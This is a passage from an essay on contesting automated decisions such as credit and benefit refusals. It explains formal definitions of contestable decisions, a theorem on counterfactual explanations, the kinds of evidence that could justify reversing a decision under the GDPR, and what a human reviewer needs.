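Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher standard, asking what evidence should make an organisation reverse its decision by its own principles. Take a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. Write y = 1 if an applicant would repay and y = 0 if she wouldn't, x for the true facts about her, and x̃ for the facts in the bank's records. The true probability that someone with facts x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂(x), and the bank lends if the probability is above a threshold τ. There are then three decisions to compare, where 1 means a loan and 0 a refusal:

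- the decision that matches what she would actually do: d* = y;
- the best decision on the true facts: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise;
- the decision that the bank actually makes: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), meaning the bank misjudged what the facts supported. A decision can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable, since even a careful bank will refuse some people who would have repaid.

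Two weaker definitions concern people similar to the applicant. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ within a small distance ε of x̃. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some such x′. Neither definition requires an error in the applicant's own case.

Their first theorem applies these definitions to counterfactual explanations. Let x_c be a counterfactual, so that d̂(x_c) ≠ d̂(x̃). If

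d(x_c) = d(x̃) and ‖x_c − x̃‖ < ε,

then the decision is somewhere contestable. In words, if a tiny change reverses the model's answer and should have made no difference, the model is wrong about at least one of the two cases. The proof is short. The model gives two different answers where the right answer is the same, so one of them must be wrong.

The theorem doesn't identify which one. Suppose that each applicant has a single score between 0 and 1, that the true probability of repayment equals the score, and that the threshold for a loan is 0.5. For scores below 0.5, the model doubles the true probability. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses her. With a score of 0.26, she would have got an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. She can fairly object that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But both true probabilities are below the threshold, so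 the bank was right to refuse her and would have been wrong to lend to an applicant with a score of 0.26.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a real example in a public German credit dataset. A model rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for a larger loan would make anyone a better risk. However, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly worse than a rule that approved everybody, so odd results aren't surprising. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove similar limits for two other common kinds of explanation. Since most models make errors somewhere, this evidence may justify a review but not a reversal.

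Discrimination is an important exception, which their proof doesn't cover because they deliberately set ethical objections aside. If a bank rejects an applicant but would have lent to an otherwise identical white applicant, it can't defend itself by showing that the loan to the white applicant would have been a mistake. Letting race decide is wrong, whichever decision better predicts repayment. So Huang and Grote can be right that one counterfactual is sometimes enough, even though the theorem holds.

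Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, the simplest of which is proof that the data was wrong. If the model is otherwise reliable, an applicant who proves that it used incorrect facts about her should win, provided that the correct facts change its decision. The woman who was refused rent support proved that her recorded income was wrong, but correcting it did not change the decision, so the error did not justify a reversal. To contest a decision on this ground, people need a copy of their data and a chance to try the model with corrected values.

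Disagreement between equally good models is a second kind of evidence. A developer makes some arbitrary choices when training a model, and different choices can lead to different answers about the same person. Suppose that 100 models are equally accurate overall, and that 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This doesn't give the chance that her own refusal was wrong, because the 70 may be right. The disagreement is a good reason for someone to review her case, but it seems too weak to reverse the decision on its own.

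The third kind is relevant evidence that the model didn't use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. She doesn't have to find a fault in the software, since her professor should base the decision on all the available evidence. It may be hard to judge how much the new evidence counts, because nobody trained the model to use it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. Their argument is strong for personal data, and the Court of Justice has at least approved of telling people how a change in their data would have affected the decision. The argument is weaker for a right to know how many rival models disagreed.

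### Challenges that don't need the real reason

A person can sometimes contest a decision successfully without a faithful explanation, although many scholars consider one necessary. If the file is short, the person can check every entry and correct any wrong data. The woman refused rent support would soon have found the entry about the lodger this way. If her file had been long, she would have needed a true explanation to know where to start.

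An inconsistency can also be enough to start a challenge. CK could see that her very good credit was inconsistent with being refused a phone contract for €10 a month, even without knowing how Dun & Bradstreet had scored her. This helped her obtain a right to a proper explanation, but not a phone contract, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

Lack of authority is an even clearer case. DOGE had no power to cancel humanities grants, so a challenge on that ground would have succeeded even if every explanation ChatGPT gave had been accurate and sensible.

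Other challenges depend on knowing the real ground for the decision. Yaojun can't rebut an assumption about his diet if the hospital tells him that his age was decisive. Someone who received a Robodebt demand could hardly object to income averaging without knowing that the system had averaged her income. A person who suspects discrimination has to connect the forbidden factor to the result. She may be able to do this without a faithful explanation, through comparison tests or internal documents, but regulators and well-funded plaintiffs can obtain these much more easily than most people, who will only ever have the explanation as evidence.

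Not every challenge to an automated decision requires a faithful explanation. But a person who disputes the substance of a decision needs true information about what would have changed it, and a false explanation can stop her from looking for that information.

### What a human reviewer needs

Under Article 22(3), a person can ask for human intervention, but the reviewer must be able to do more than correct one number, rerun the model and accept its answer, as the benefits office did. The reviewer needs the authority to depart from the model and enough time to read the file.

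The reviewer also needs material that would be useless to the claimant or that the claimant may not be allowed to see. The Vienna expert's list is a poor explanation for CK, but a reviewer with technical help could use its formula, values and ranges to check whether the stated reason was the real one. She should also be able to change details in the file and rerun the model. Other people's files would let her see whether the office treated similar claims alike, which a claimant usually can't find out because those people have a right to privacy. The model's error rate on similar files would help her decide how much weight to give its answer.

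The reviewer should read the file and the claimant's evidence and reach a provisional view before she sees the model's reasons. Otherwise she may only check the income, as the office did.

In the rent case, she would probably ask about the supposed partner. If she then wants to uphold the refusal because of him, she is relying on a ground the claimant has never had a chance to answer. She should tell the claimant about the entry before deciding, so the claimant can send proof that the lodger has moved out.
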